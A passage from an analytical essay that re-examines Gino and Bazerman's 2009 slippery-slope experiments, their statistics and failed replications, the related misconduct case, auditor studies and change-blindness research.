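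Neither measure involved asking approvers what they had noticed. Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), set out four requirements for a good test of awareness. It should be reliable, so that answers are not affected by factors such as a wish to please the experimenter. It should also concern the information that drove the decision, take place during the decision or as soon afterwards as possible, and give people the same cues they had when they decided. A good test for the penny jars might have been to show approvers the last picture again and ask whether the estimate was within 10 per cent.

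Newell and Shanks also distinguish between the immediate reason for a choice and the earlier events that produced that reason. Someone who orders spinach because she believes it is healthy knows why she chose it, even if she has forgotten that the belief came from her mother. Similarly, an approver may not realise that ten rising estimates have raised her idea of what the jars hold. But if she signs because she now thinks they hold $13, both her decision and her reason for it are conscious.

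Newell and Shanks are sceptical about unconscious influences on decisions in general. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues agree in *Why decision making may not require awareness* that research has not established an "intelligent cognitive unconscious", but they warn against concluding that there are no unconscious influences at all. An unconscious process could have affected the approvers in Study 3, but Gino and Bazerman did not measure it in a way that would separate it from easier decisions or altered beliefs.

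### Paying for the right answer

Even on a flat fee, approvers might have accepted figures they doubted because they wanted to be agreeable or didn't care much about the task. A reviewer raised this concern about Study 3, and Gino and Bazerman responded with Study 4, in which 65 people earned $1 for each correct verdict and so missed out on a dollar if they accepted an inflated estimate.

Approvals fell sharply, but the gradual group still accepted 19 per cent of the last six estimates, compared with 3 per cent in the abrupt group. Gino and Bazerman saw this as further support for the role of implicit biases.

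But the new pay scheme also changed what an approval meant, as they acknowledged. An approver was now stating that the estimate was within 10 per cent of the truth, and had a financial reason to be right. The simplest explanation for a wrong answer under those terms is that the person believed it. More people in the gradual group may have thought the jars held at least $12.73.

The guesses from Study 2 make this plausible. If they followed a bell curve, between a tenth and a fifth of the gradual group would have guessed above $12.73, depending on whether one uses the average over all four rounds or Round 13 alone. Almost nobody in the abrupt group would have. In Study 4, 19 per cent of the gradual group and 3 per cent of the abrupt group approved. The two experiments had different participants in different cities, so the match is only rough, but it suggests that a shift in beliefs as large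 as the one in Study 2 could account for most of the approvals in Study 4.

Moral blindness could also have played a part. An approver who isn't thinking about cheating might look less carefully at the jar and so accept a figure she would otherwise have questioned. She would still end up with a mistaken belief about the money, but moral blindness would explain why she failed to check. Study 4 did not measure why approvers failed to check.

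The approver's own conduct in Study 4 is also hard to call unethical. Gino and Bazerman's definition required her to profit from accepting an exaggerated estimate, and in Study 4 she lost money by doing so. The estimator still had a motive to exaggerate, since an approved estimate of $14 earned him $1.12. An unusually generous approver might have given up her dollar so that he would be paid, though this seems unlikely to explain many approvals.

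An experimenter could test the moral explanation by removing the wrongdoer. Approvers might judge readings from a coin-counting machine that slowly drifts out of adjustment, again earning $1 for each correct verdict. If the gradual group still accepted more of the wrong readings, a general tendency to adjust one's beliefs to the figures one sees would be enough to explain Study 4. If the gap appeared only when the figures came from a person with something to gain, there would be a much stronger case that people specifically overlook gradual changes in ethical conduct.

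### Counting decisions as if they were people

The published test for Study 2 contains a clear error. Gino and Bazerman compared approval rates of 43 and 12 per cent with a chi-squared test, which measures how far the observed numbers of approvals depart from those expected if the groups did not differ. They reported a value of 24.10 from 200 decisions, but 74 people made two decisions each, which gives only 148.

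The number 200 probably came from treating the percentages as counts, as though each group had made 100 decisions. Entering 43 and 12 approvals out of 100 gives 24.10. The actual counts, 32 and 9 out of 74, give about 17.9. Chance alone would produce a difference that large only about twice in 100,000 experiments, so the error does not change the conclusion.

A more serious problem is that all the chi-squared tests of the overall approval rates, like the larger t-value for the first experiment, treat one person's decisions as if they came from different people. Somebody inclined to trust other people's estimates may sign all six, and her six signatures then provide little more evidence about the effect of the gradual path than one would.

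The published averages and approval counts are enough for a rough correction. The figures below give the gap between the groups in standard errors, which measure how much such a gap would vary by chance. Researchers usually call a gap of more than about two standard errors significant.

| Comparison | Treating every decision as independent | Counting each person once |
|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | 4.2 | at least 3.7 |
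| Study 3, paid for approving | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| Study 3, flat fee | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| Study 4 | 5.2 | 2.7 |

Gino and Bazerman did report some tests that count each person once. In their main analysis of Study 3, which did so with both kinds of pay combined, the paths differed by about 3.9 standard errors. The test of the guesses in Study 2 (t = 3.65) and the tests of individual rounds also counted each person once. For Study 4, they published no such test comparing the two groups over all six rounds.

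All four gaps remain significant after the correction, but the evidence is weakest for the flat-fee version of Study 3 and for Study 4, the two comparisons that matter most for ruling out a profit motive. Chance alone would produce gaps as large as these two roughly once in 70 to 100 experiments.

The result of Study 4 also depends on few people. The gradual group approved inflated estimates 36 times in total, and the published statistics imply that these approvals came from between 8 and 14 of its 32 members. In the abrupt group, 4 of 33 people approved at least one.

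## Attempts to repeat the result, and the missing data

Results that depend on so few people need repeating, and two later tests did not find the effect. Bazerman took part in a direct replication (a new study that repeats the original procedure as closely as possible) and reported in February 2025 that it had not confirmed the result. *Slipping on Stereotypes* (Bodenschatz and Walkowitz, 2021) used the same audit setting with 681 participants and found no general slippery-slope effect. The original data might help explain the disagreement, but Bazerman does not have them.

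### The direct replication

In a statement on Many Co-Authors dated 25 February 2025, Bazerman wrote that he had participated in a direct replication of "a representative study" from the 2009 paper. He wrote that it did not confirm the original results and that he had therefore "lost faith in the paper's claims". He did not accuse anyone of altering the data.

The statement gives no sample size or estimate, and the link to the details is missing. The study is probably *Replication of Gino and Bazerman (2009, Study 1)* by Fong and colleagues (2025), which is listed in FORRT's *Studies published in the 2020s*, a page in a public database of replications. The study's title has the same form as the title of another replication Bazerman co-wrote in 2025. If this is the study he meant, the "representative study" was the first penny-jar experiment.

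The listing does not give the size of the sample or the effect either, so the failure is hard to weigh. Bazerman's wording could describe a large study that found no difference between the groups, or a small one that found a difference too uncertain to count as a replication.

Bazerman has also withdrawn his support from two papers he wrote with Gino and Lisa Shu, in each case after a replication failed. The first, from 2010, concerned outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its outcome. In its second study, chance outcomes influenced observers' judgments of how ethical a decision was, especially when the victim was identified. Li, Moore and colleagues (2025) repeated that study in *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)*, with Bazerman as a co-author, and reported that their preregistered key analysis did not reaffirm the original result. The second paper, from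 2011, examined whether people who cheat go on to disengage morally. In May 2025, Bazerman wrote on Many Co-Authors that a replication of one of its studies had failed too.

Bazerman's account is somewhat credible because he had a reason to want his own result to hold up. By 2025 he also had a reason to distance himself from his work with Gino, since Harvard had found that she committed research misconduct in other papers. But he was reporting failures of his own findings before that case began. According to a City Journal review of his book *Inside an Academic Scandal*, he and his colleagues announced in 2020, three years before Harvard placed Gino on leave, that they could not repeat a well-known result he had published in 2012.

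Failed replications are common in this area of psychology, and a failure is not in itself evidence of anything improper. FORRT's page on the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, which published the 2009 paper, lists 58 studies and records at least one replication attempt for 38 of them. For 20 of the 38, including the 2009 paper, every recorded attempt failed. For 11, every attempt succeeded, and the other seven had mixed results. These figures do not show how much of the journal's work would replicate, since researchers may prefer to retest findings they doubt.

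If the replication was precise enough, its failure is evidence against the effects of earlier exposure and a shift in belief as well as that of the small steps. A successful replication could not have separated the effect of the small steps from the other two. But if two large groups approved equally often, none of the three is likely to have had much influence, unless something else pushed the other way.

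This reasoning would not hold if nearly everyone in the replication gave the same answer. Under the original pay scheme, approving all of the last six estimates was profitable on average. If the participants had worked this out, they would have approved the estimates in both conditions, whatever they had noticed or believed, and the replication would have found no difference. The approval rates in each group would show whether this happened.

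### A larger test in the same setting

Bodenschatz and Walkowitz's sample was nine times as large as the one in the first penny-jar experiment. The size matters because failing to find an effect counts against it only if the test would probably have detected a real one.

When an experimenter divides N people equally between two groups, the standard error of the difference between them is about 2/√N standard deviations. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect 2.8 times as large as its standard error. For 681 people, this gives:

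smallest effect with an 80 per cent chance of detection = 2.8 × 2/√681 ≈ 0.21 standard deviations

The effect in the first penny-jar experiment was about 0.86 standard deviations, four times as large as 0.21. If approvals varied from person to person as much as they did in that experiment, the smaller effect would be a gap of about 7 percentage points in approval rates, compared with 28 there.

This calculation assumes that all 681 people took part in a single comparison between the gradual and abrupt conditions. If only some of them did, the test was less sensitive. The table shows how much difference this would make and includes the original sample of 76 for reference.

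| People in the comparison | Smallest effect with an 80% chance of detection | The same effect as a gap in approval rates | Largest effect a non-significant result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76 | 0.65 | 21 points | 0.91 |
| 170 | 0.43 | 14 points | 0.60 |
| 340 | 0.30 | 10 points | 0.43 |
| 681 | 0.21 | 7 points | 0.30 |

The last column is useful when a study's exact estimate is unknown. A non-significant difference lies within about two standard errors of zero, and the upper end of its 95 per cent confidence interval is about two standard errors above the difference. The interval therefore includes no effect larger than about four standard errors.

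A replication with only 76 people could have missed significance without contradicting the original estimate of 0.86, so the unknown size of Bazerman's replication matters a great deal. In Bodenschatz and Walkowitz's study, even a comparison using a quarter of the sample would have been enough to exclude an effect as large as the original.

The true effect could have been much smaller than 0.86, since the original experiment's margin of error extends down to about 0.4. Even so, a comparison using all 681 people would detect an effect of 0.4 more than 99 per cent of the time, and one using half of them would do so about 95 per cent of the time.

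An even smaller effect would be compatible with the later result but would make the original results surprising. If the true effect was 0.30, the largest compatible with a non-significant result from the full sample, an experiment with 76 people would detect it only about a quarter of the time. Gino and Bazerman reported significant differences in all four of their experiments. With an effect of that size and their sample sizes, the chance of this would be about 1 in 180.

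The original sessions may have had some feature that produced a real effect and that later researchers did not reproduce. For instance, Bodenschatz and Walkowitz were studying gender, and if they told approvers whether an estimator was a man or a woman, those approvers knew something that the 2009 approvers did not. But an effect that disappeared because of such a detail would be a poor basis for claims about auditors and supervisors, who usually know a great deal about the people they check.

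The four published experiments may also give a misleading picture. This can happen without dishonesty, for example if researchers try several analyses and report only those that worked, or leave unsuccessful experiments unpublished. Unpublished failures alone could hardly account for these results, though. If there were no effect, only about one experiment in 40 would produce a significant difference in the predicted direction, so four successes would take about 160 attempts on average. The published figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

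### The weight of the gender results

Bodenschatz and Walkowitz mainly studied gender. Their working paper was subtitled "Gender Effects in the Erosion of Ethical Behavior". When the *Journal of Economic Psychology* accepted it, the subtitle referred to "Interactive Gender Effects", according to Walkowitz's publication list (2024, *Articles in Peer-Reviewed Journals*).

An interactive effect depends on a combination of factors. In an audit game, for example, the gradual path might make a difference when men judge women's estimates but not when women do, even though it makes no difference on average.

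Subgroup results deserve less weight than the general result because they come from fewer people. Dividing 681 participants by the approver's gender and the estimator's gender would leave about 170 people in each of the four pairings. The smallest effect that an experimenter could reliably detect within a pairing would be 0.43, twice as large as in the full sample. Testing four pairings also makes a false positive more likely. If the gradual path had no effect in any of them, the probability of at least one significant result would still be about 19 per cent.

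A significant result in one pairing and a non-significant result in another would not show that gender matters. If the measured effect was 0.35 in the first pairing and 0.20 in the second, only the first would be significant. But the difference between them would be 0.15, with a standard error of about 0.22, so the two pairings could easily have the same true effect. The true difference between two pairings would have to be about 0.6 for the experimenter to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

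An average effect near zero also means that a large increase in one pairing must be offset by decreases in others. If the gradual path raised approvals by 0.45 standard deviations in one of four equal pairings, it would have to lower them by an average of 0.15 in the other three, making people in those pairings slightly less likely to approve misconduct that had developed gradually. Gino and Bazerman's benchmark explanation gives no reason to expect the effect to depend on anyone's gender.

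A gender effect is still possible. People might trust men and women differently, and that might affect how they respond when someone's estimates start to rise. Researchers could test this by predicting which pairing will show the effect, and in which direction, before collecting a second sample. If the same pairing showed the effect again, it would be much harder to attribute to chance, but if a different pairing did, the first result was probably noise.

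### Who has the original data

Six of Gino's co-authors created the website Many Co-Authors. They include Bazerman and Uri Simonsohn, one of three researchers behind Data Colada, a blog that investigates suspicious data. On the site, the six ask her co-authors whether Gino was involved in collecting the data for each study, whether they ever had access to the raw data, and whether they have the data needed to reproduce the published results.

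Many Co-Authors records that, for all four experiments in the 2009 paper, Gino was involved in collecting the data, and Bazerman never had access to the raw data and does not have the data needed to reproduce the results. It includes only one response to each question, so the record depends on Bazerman's account.

"Involved" here can mean running a study, managing the research assistants who ran it, or receiving the data from somebody else. It does not imply that Gino did anything improper, and research assistants or the laboratories may still have copies of the files.

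The division of labour seems to have been common in Gino's collaborations. Fortune (2023) reported that as many as 148 researchers had written papers with her. Data Colada wrote that, to the best of its knowledge, none of her co-authors had carried out or helped with the data collection for the studies it had questioned. A co-author who was not involved in collecting the data can check the reasoning and the writing but has little chance of finding a problem in the data.

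Another paper by Gino and Bazerman, written with three others, shows how much the raw data can reveal. *Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient and decreases dishonest self-reports* (Shu, Mazar and colleagues, 2012) claimed that people are more honest when they sign a declaration before filling in a form instead of afterwards. Bazerman and two other colleagues later tried to extend the finding to online forms, but their experiments repeatedly failed. They then repeated one of the original laboratory experiments with a much larger sample, and that failed too.

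While the team was writing up the failure, one member noticed a problem in the 2012 data. In one experiment, an insurance company's customers reported their odometer readings. The researchers had supposedly assigned these customers to the two forms at random, but the groups' earlier readings differed by far more than chance would normally produce. The team published the full data in 2020, so others could examine them.

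Data Colada reported further signs of fabrication in 2021. City Journal explains that the customers' mileages were spread evenly from zero to 50,000 and then stopped abruptly, whereas real drivers' mileages tend to cluster around a typical distance. Dan Ariely, the co-author who supplied the file, said someone must have altered it before he received it. The insurance company said its own data were different and did not support the claim. Gino was not responsible for that experiment.

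Data Colada later raised a separate concern about one of the paper's laboratory experiments. The data were sorted by two columns, but a few rows were out of place, and those rows strongly favoured the hypothesis.

The even spread of the mileages and the misplaced rows were visible only in the individual records. Mileages spread evenly between zero and 50,000 have an average of 25,000 and a standard deviation of about 14,400, and mileages that cluster around a typical distance could have the same average and standard deviation. The average was suspiciously high, and Bazerman questioned it before publication, but he accepted a co-author's explanation that the readings might cover more than a year.

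Only the summary figures from the 2009 paper are public. They can reveal some mistakes, such as the wrong number of decisions in the test for Study 2. Percentages that match whole numbers of people offer only limited reassurance, because any dataset, true or false, would produce them if they were calculated correctly.

The missing files could support the paper's findings as easily as undermine them. An unaltered record from the laboratory computers, showing each participant's decisions and response times in order, would be good evidence that the published results reflect what participants did. Researchers could then focus on how the original sessions differed from the later ones.

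### The misconduct case and the paper's status

None of this amounts to a finding of misconduct in the 2009 paper. Harvard's findings about Gino concern four other papers.

In June 2023, after an 18-month investigation, Harvard placed her on administrative leave and asked that those four papers be retracted. According to The Atlantic, Harvard's report of nearly 1,300 pages concluded that she had "committed research misconduct intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly" in those papers. Harvard applied the "preponderance of the evidence" standard, which requires a claim to be more likely true than not.

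Gino denies any wrongdoing. She sued Harvard and the bloggers behind Data Colada, and a court dismissed her claims against them. Harvard revoked her tenure and fired her in May 2025. That August, it filed a counterclaim alleging that a file she had provided in her defence had also been tampered with. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig has supported her.

Harvard's findings are a reason to seek independent confirmation of Gino's other work, but they cannot show what happened in experiments they do not cover. The failed tests are better evidence about the slippery-slope effect, because they examined it directly and would count against it even if all the data in the 2009 paper were genuine.

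The 2009 paper does not appear to have been retracted. FORRT's database lists it without a retraction label, whereas the title of the 2012 paper by Shu and colleagues is listed with "RETRACTED" at the start. This is weak evidence, since retraction notices can be missing from a database or added late.

Bazerman's statement about the 2009 paper is not a retraction either. It is on a separate website, so people who find the paper in the journal's archive may not learn that he no longer stands by it. Co-authors may also disagree about whether to retract a paper. In 2020, Bazerman was inclined to retract the 2012 paper after the failed replications, but his co-authors voted against it. The paper was retracted only after Data Colada analyzed the insurance data.

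## Auditors judging a finance chief's gradual misreporting

Gino and Bazerman illustrated their claim with an auditor, but the approvers in their first experiment were mostly students looking at jars of pennies. In *Why Financial Executives Do Bad Things*, Rose, Rose and colleagues (2020) tested practising auditors and reported in the abstract that the auditors "do not react to the slippery slope condition". In that condition, a manager had given away leftover mugs or polo shirts against company policy. None of the auditors saw misreporting that grew over time, so the result is not evidence for or against the slippery-slope effect.

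In other, more closely related experiments, auditors dealt with misstatements that had built up over several years, or reviewed work whose quality slowly changed. Their decisions depended on what had come before, though not always for the reasons Gino and Bazerman proposed.

### The warranty case

Ninety-three auditors from two of the Big Four accounting firms took part during a training session. All held the rank of senior, and they had spent an average of 3.65 years at their firms. Eleven failed a check that they had read the case properly and four did not finish, which left 78.

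The auditors read about a division of a consumer goods company that had started selling a product with a ten-year warranty. The division's controller, the manager responsible for its accounts, had estimated that the warranty would cost $1.5 million, the low end of a range that went up to about $2 million. The division had made $42 million before this expense and needed $40.5 million to meet its target, so $1.5 million was the most it could record without falling short.

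Every auditor saw the same estimate, but Rose and colleagues varied two other details of the case. One was whether the controller had broken a minor rule. The chief financial officer had asked him to find cheap year-end gifts for the staff, and he had noticed some mugs and shirts left over from a marketing campaign. Company policy prohibited giving marketing items to employees. Some auditors read that he gave away the mugs and shirts anyway, and others read that he did not.

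The other detail was the "tone at the top", the ethical example set by senior management. The harsh finance chief pushed aggressively to meet analysts' earnings forecasts and yelled at employees in the hallways. The kind one wanted people to make good decisions and praised them when they did.

The auditors then rated the overall risk of financial statement fraud at the company from 0 (very low) to 7 (very high). Their average ratings were:

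| Finance chief | Controller gave the gifts away | Controller did not |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 5.18 | 5.19 |
| Kind | 4.12 | 3.89 |

Auditors rated the risk at 5.19 on average under the harsh chief and 4.01 under the kind one, a difference that would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand experiments. The gifts made almost no difference. Ratings averaged 4.66 when the controller gave them away and 4.59 when he did not.

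These figures come from the paper's table, which covers 82 auditors rather than 78, probably because it includes the four who did not finish. The paper's text gives slightly different test statistics and an average of 5.28 for the harsh chief, but the conclusions are the same.

The harsh chief was aggressive about earnings and also unkind, so the ratings alone cannot show which trait worried the auditors. When Rose and colleagues asked about each trait separately, the auditors saw aggressiveness about earnings as the greater danger.

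The experiment was too small to rule out an effect of the gifts. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.5 points lower to about 0.7 points higher, so the gifts could have had some effect, but a much smaller one than the finance chief's behaviour.

In a companion study, Rose and colleagues examined how executives themselves behave. They found that breaking the gift rule first did not generally make controllers and executive MBA students more willing to understate the warranty expense. Under a harsh chief, it made them less willing.

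### Why the null result does not test the claim

The auditors in this experiment saw only one year's warranty estimate, so their ratings are not evidence for or against the slippery-slope effect. Equal ratings from two groups, one that saw the estimates worsen slowly and one that saw them drop suddenly to the same level, would have been evidence against it. If auditors had watched the estimates worsen year after year without objecting, that would have been some evidence for it, though weak without a comparison group that saw a sudden drop.

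Rose and colleagues used "slippery slope" in its other sense, a person's own slide from small violations to larger ones. They chose a minor violation unrelated to accounting, giving away a mug, because someone who has already fudged one figure may fudge the next to stay consistent. This suited their question, but it removed the series of similar acts that Gino and Bazerman's benchmark explanation depends on, since giving away a mug provides no benchmark for a warranty estimate.

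Even if the controller is described as moving from a small violation to a large one in full view of the auditor, the result is hard to interpret. Rose and colleagues predicted that the giveaway would make auditors more suspicious of him. Gino and Bazerman's explanation suggests that, if anything, it would make his later misconduct seem more normal. Equal ratings could mean that neither effect occurred or that the two cancelled out.

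The most likely explanation is that the auditors thought the gifts were irrelevant. Seven experienced controllers had told the researchers beforehand that the violation was very minor, and the company was probably going to recycle the items or give them to charity. Rose and colleagues thought the auditors were right not to react, because the executives in the companion study had not become more likely to misreport after breaking the gift rule.

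The main question also did not measure approval, since an auditor can think a company has a high risk of fraud and still accept a particular figure in its accounts. Rose and colleagues also asked how appropriate the warranty estimate was, which is closer to what an approver decides. The finance chief's harsh tone made auditors more worried about fraud, but neither the tone nor the gifts had a significant effect on their judgment of the estimate.

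Small changes would turn the warranty case into a real test. With sales held constant, one group could see estimates of $2 million, $1.83 million, $1.67 million and $1.5 million over four years, while another saw $2 million three times and then $1.5 million. Both groups would then decide whether to accept the last figure. Giving half of each group a page with all four years side by side would show whether the gradual group had missed the trend.

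### Misstatements that build up over years

In *Interactive Auditor-Client Negotiations*, Hatfield, Mullis and Trotman (2022) report the experiment closest to Gino and Bazerman's audit example. They paired experienced auditors with financial officers and had each pair negotiate online over how much of a misstatement the client should correct. The pairs agreed on smaller corrections when the misstatement had accumulated over time.

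This supports the idea that auditors are more lenient about problems that have built up, but it does not show that they overlook them, because the misstatement was the subject of the negotiation.

The researchers explained this differently. In the abstract of a 2019 conference version of *Interactive Auditor-Client Negotiations*, they wrote that auditors felt some blame for an accumulated misstatement because they had let earlier corrections pass. The 2022 abstract puts more emphasis on bargaining leverage, which affected the arguments each side used and how persuasive those arguments were. Past leniency could weaken an auditor's position, since a client can ask why an error that was acceptable last year has to be corrected now. The client in Gino and Bazerman's example could ask the same in year four.

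The pairs also agreed on smaller corrections to accumulated misstatements when the correction would have raised the client's income rather than lowered it. Clients argued, often successfully, that leaving income at the lower figure was more conservative. The auditors were therefore especially lenient about errors that understated the client's profit. Accounting fraud usually overstates profit, so this leniency may have had little to do with tolerance of misconduct.

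An older experiment shows that the reference point matters even when auditors have all the relevant figures. Suppose a company makes $1 million a year and understates a liability by another $30,000 each year. Its auditor requires a correction when an error exceeds $50,000. She lets the error pass every year if she looks only at the amount added that year, but asks for a correction in the second year if she looks at the total, which is then $60,000.

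Audit firms used both methods. Nelson, Smith and Palmrose (2005) gave auditors a summary of misstatements in one format or the other and found that the auditors were more likely to require a correction when the format made the error look larger. The effect held for misstatements of different sizes and degrees of subjectivity.

An auditor who looks only at this year's addition to an error resembles an observer who compares each act with the last. But she does so because of the form she was given, and may not have grown used to the misreporting. A simple remedy is for the form to show the accumulated error as well. The researchers recommended requiring a correction whenever either number was material, meaning large enough to matter to investors. The US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted that approach in 2006.

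### A standard that became stricter

In *The effects of prevalence induced concept change on audit scepticism judgements* (2024), Richins, Trotman and Yang studied auditors whose standard changed while they reviewed other auditors' work. They asked 67 practising auditors in Australia to read 100 short descriptions of how an audit team had handled an issue. After each one, the auditors judged whether the team had shown enough professional scepticism, the questioning attitude that auditing standards require.

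The researchers wrote strong, medium and weak versions of each case with the help of a retired audit partner. Everyone saw the same first 40 cases, about a third of them weak. One group then continued with the same mix, while the other saw weak cases fall to 15 per cent of the next 20 cases and 5 per cent of the last 40. Strong cases replaced the missing weak ones.

Over the last 60 cases, auditors who saw a stable mix passed 48.6 per cent of the weak cases, while those who saw weak cases become rare passed only 34.9 per cent. Auditors became stricter as the work improved, which psychologists call prevalence-induced concept change, a tendency to widen a category (here, inadequate work) when clear examples of it become less common.

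The evidence is weaker than those percentages suggest. The groups already differed somewhat in strictness during the first 40 cases, and the published statistics imply that adjusting for this reduces the gap from about 14 percentage points to about 9. The reported p-value of 0.025 is for a one-sided test, and the more common two-sided test would give about 0.05. Each auditor in the improving group saw only about five weak cases among the last 60, so a single answer changed that auditor's score by about 20 percentage points. The groups did not differ significantly on medium and strong cases.

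If the effect is real, professionals' standards can shift with the cases they have seen recently. But Richins and colleagues did not test whether auditors become more lenient as work gets worse, which is the direction that matters for overlooked misconduct. They also changed how often weak cases appeared rather than how weak each one was, and no group experienced a sudden change for comparison. Their result therefore bears more on the effect of exposure than on the effect of gradual change.

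### What professionals have that students lack

The most obvious difference between auditors and the students in the penny-jar study is training, which can alert auditors to particular warning signs, as the warranty case seems to show. US auditing standards list aggressive, intimidating management as a risk factor for fraud, and the auditors responded strongly to it. But such training will not necessarily help them notice a slow change in a client's estimates.

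Experience did not seem to protect the auditors in the Australian experiment. When Richins and colleagues repeated their analysis using only people with at least the average six years of experience, the statistical evidence for the shift became stronger despite the smaller sample. *Anchoring and adjustment effects on audit judgments*, a 2021 paper, reports an experiment with 85 auditors in Switzerland that found signs of anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a starting number. A rising series of estimates could shift an auditor's beliefs in a similar way, as it may have done with the penny-jar approvers.

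Auditors also have written standards, but a fixed limit prevents drift in an auditor's own standard only if she can tell when the client has crossed it. The students had a fixed limit of 10 per cent and could not apply it reliably because they could not count the pennies. An auditor looking at a ten-year warranty on a new product has a similar problem, because nobody knows yet how many units will fail.

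The previous year's file should make gradual changes easier to catch, since the auditor does not have to rely on memory, but it can also encourage her to carry old judgments forward. In an experiment described in *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors’ Risk Assessment Accuracy*, audit staff who received forms already filled in with the previous year's risk ratings tended to keep those ratings and so missed changes in the client's risks. The warranty case could not show whether earlier figures help or hinder auditors, because the product was too new to have a warranty history.

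Pay also differed, since no payment depended on the auditors' ratings in the warranty case. If the 2009 figures are sound, this difference alone would not remove the effect, because the gap persisted when the penny-jar approvers received a flat fee. The warranty case also left out the fees that give real auditors a reason to keep a client happy.

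## Gradual changes that people fail to see

Gino and Bazerman explained the slippery-slope effect partly by comparing it to change blindness, the psychologists' term for people's failure to notice large changes in what they see. People often miss such a change even when it happens slowly in full view, though they can easily see it once somebody points it out. Change blindness could explain how an approver loses track of how far a series of estimates has risen, but not why she would accept an estimate of $13.59 for a jar that holds $10 and is on the screen in front of her.

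### Why slow changes draw no attention

A sudden change in an otherwise still scene produces a transient, a brief flicker or motion signal that draws the eye to the change. If a blink, an eye movement or a blank screen hides that signal, people often miss the change. A distraction elsewhere in the picture can have the same effect. In *Change Blindness as a Result of 'Mudsplashes'*, O'Regan, Rensink and Clark (1999) briefly showed a few small shapes over a picture, like mud on a windscreen, and found that people could miss large changes even though the shapes did not cover them.

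Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000), in *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, removed the distraction. They made pairs of photographs that differed in one respect, such as a chimney that was present in only one. When they swapped the pictures instantly, nine viewers found 97 per cent of the objects that appeared or vanished and 92 per cent of the colour changes.

Other participants watched the same changes as 12-second films in which one picture slowly dissolved into the other. They knew something would change and had to click on it at the end. A comparison group saw the first picture for about 11 seconds, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and then the second picture.

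People found 64 per cent of the objects that slowly appeared or vanished, compared with 57 per cent when a blank screen hid the change, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They did worse with slow colour changes, finding 31 per cent compared with 41 per cent when a blank screen hid the change. Simons and colleagues suggested that people notice a half-faded chimney because it looks transparent, whereas every shade between two colours looks normal. A misstatement that grows by a few points a year is more like a slow colour change, since each year's figure is plausible on its own.

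Even 31 per cent is probably too generous. People who saw only one picture from each pair, and guessed what might change colour, were right 20 per cent of the time. If those who missed a slow change guessed equally well, the share who really saw it was:

(0.31 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) ≈ 14 per cent

The same correction gives about 26 per cent for colour changes hidden by a blank screen.

Viewers' expectations may have made the slow changes harder to find. Simons and colleagues suspected that people watching a continuous film expect to notice any change, so they make little effort to memorise the opening scene. People who expect an interruption know they will have to remember it. One participant in a pilot study worked this out. She studied the opening image, closed her eyes until the film ended, and then looked for differences. The café manager who compares a January timesheet with a December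 one does much the same.

### Faces and floors

The colour changes in those films covered only about 2 per cent of the picture on average, so viewers might have been looking elsewhere. David, Laloyaux and colleagues (2006), in *Change blindness to gradual changes in facial expressions*, tested changes in faces, which people normally watch closely. They photographed scenes with three actors and made one actor's face change over 12 seconds between a neutral and an emotional expression. They asked twenty students to watch these films and press a key as soon as they noticed a gradual change.

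| What changed | Instant change | Change hidden by a blank screen | Slow change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects added or removed (Simons and colleagues) | 97% | 57% | 64% |
| Colours (Simons and colleagues) | 92% | 41% | 31% |
| Facial expressions (David and colleagues) | 84% | about three times the slow rate | 15% |

David and colleagues did not count a correct click if the participant admitted to guessing, so their 15 per cent is more comparable with the corrected 14 per cent for colours than with the raw 31 per cent. However, students noticed slow changes in expression more often than slow colour changes in the same scenes.

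People can also miss a slow change in something large and central. In *Memory representations during slow change blindness*, Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024) showed people 20-second videos in which a big area, such as the floor of a room, changed colour over 16 seconds. Of 417 participants in one experiment, 96.6 per cent did not report the change, even though the researchers had told them that parts of the image might change and had just asked them about that area. The videos also contained three quick changes that might have distracted people, but viewers in the researchers' earlier work did about as badly without them.

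### What people remember of a change they missed

People who miss a change may still have taken in its result. Hollingworth and Henderson (2004), in *Sustained change blindness to incremental scene rotation*, rotated a scene one degree at a time, and many people came to see a very different viewpoint as a continuation of the original. *Undetected changes in visible stimuli influence subsequent decisions* (Laloyaux, Devue and colleagues, 2007) reports that half of the participants in the rotation study had still not noticed the change after 48 degrees. But when the scene jumped back to its starting position after 20 or 30 unnoticed degrees, most people saw the jump. They must have updated their memory of the scene as it rotated, or the original view would have looked familiar.

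This is the visual experiment closest to Gino and Bazerman's induction mechanism. Each new view became the reference point for the next, so a viewer who accepted every small change ended up accepting a view very different from the first.

Hollingworth and Henderson proposed that the visual system ignores differences below a certain threshold. Eye and head movements create small mismatches between one glance and the next, and a person who mistook each one for a change in the world would have frequent false alarms. An auditor has a similar reason to ignore small differences. Honest accounts vary from year to year, and she could not finish the audit if she investigated every variation.

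Laloyaux and colleagues tested whether unnoticed changes affect later choices. They asked 49 students to memorise faces in eight scenes, without mentioning that an expression would slowly change in four of them. After each scene, the students picked the face they had seen from five pictures that ran from the starting expression to the final one. The researchers analysed only the answers of the 35 students who reported nothing unusual.

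When the face had not changed, these students chose the correct picture 52 per cent of the time. When it had changed, their most common choice was a picture three-quarters of the way towards the final expression. They were also less confident about their choices, as though they sensed a problem without knowing what it was.

The result does not prove that the students had stored a blend of everything they saw. Only the starting picture was significantly less popular than the favourite, and Laloyaux and colleagues acknowledged a simpler explanation, that some students may have been unsure and guessed near the middle while others remembered what they saw last. Mitroff, Simons and Franconeri had already disputed earlier claims that people detect changes without being aware of them.

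Psychologists also disagree about why people miss the change when they still have some memory of the earlier scene. One view is that people remember both the earlier and the later state but never compare them. Frey and colleagues found signs that a comparison would not have helped. Their participants had a fairly precise memory of the most recent colours, but they lost this memory when they saw a new picture. Their lasting memory was too coarse for them to tell yellow from orange.

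Frey and colleagues supported this with a control experiment in which the floor or other large area stayed the same colour. After a distracting picture, people were about as likely to accept a similar colour they had never seen as the one they had been looking at for 20 seconds. They would probably have rejected a very different colour, because participants in the other experiments usually did in the same test. The researchers therefore predicted that people would notice a slow change if it went far enough, for instance from orange to blue.

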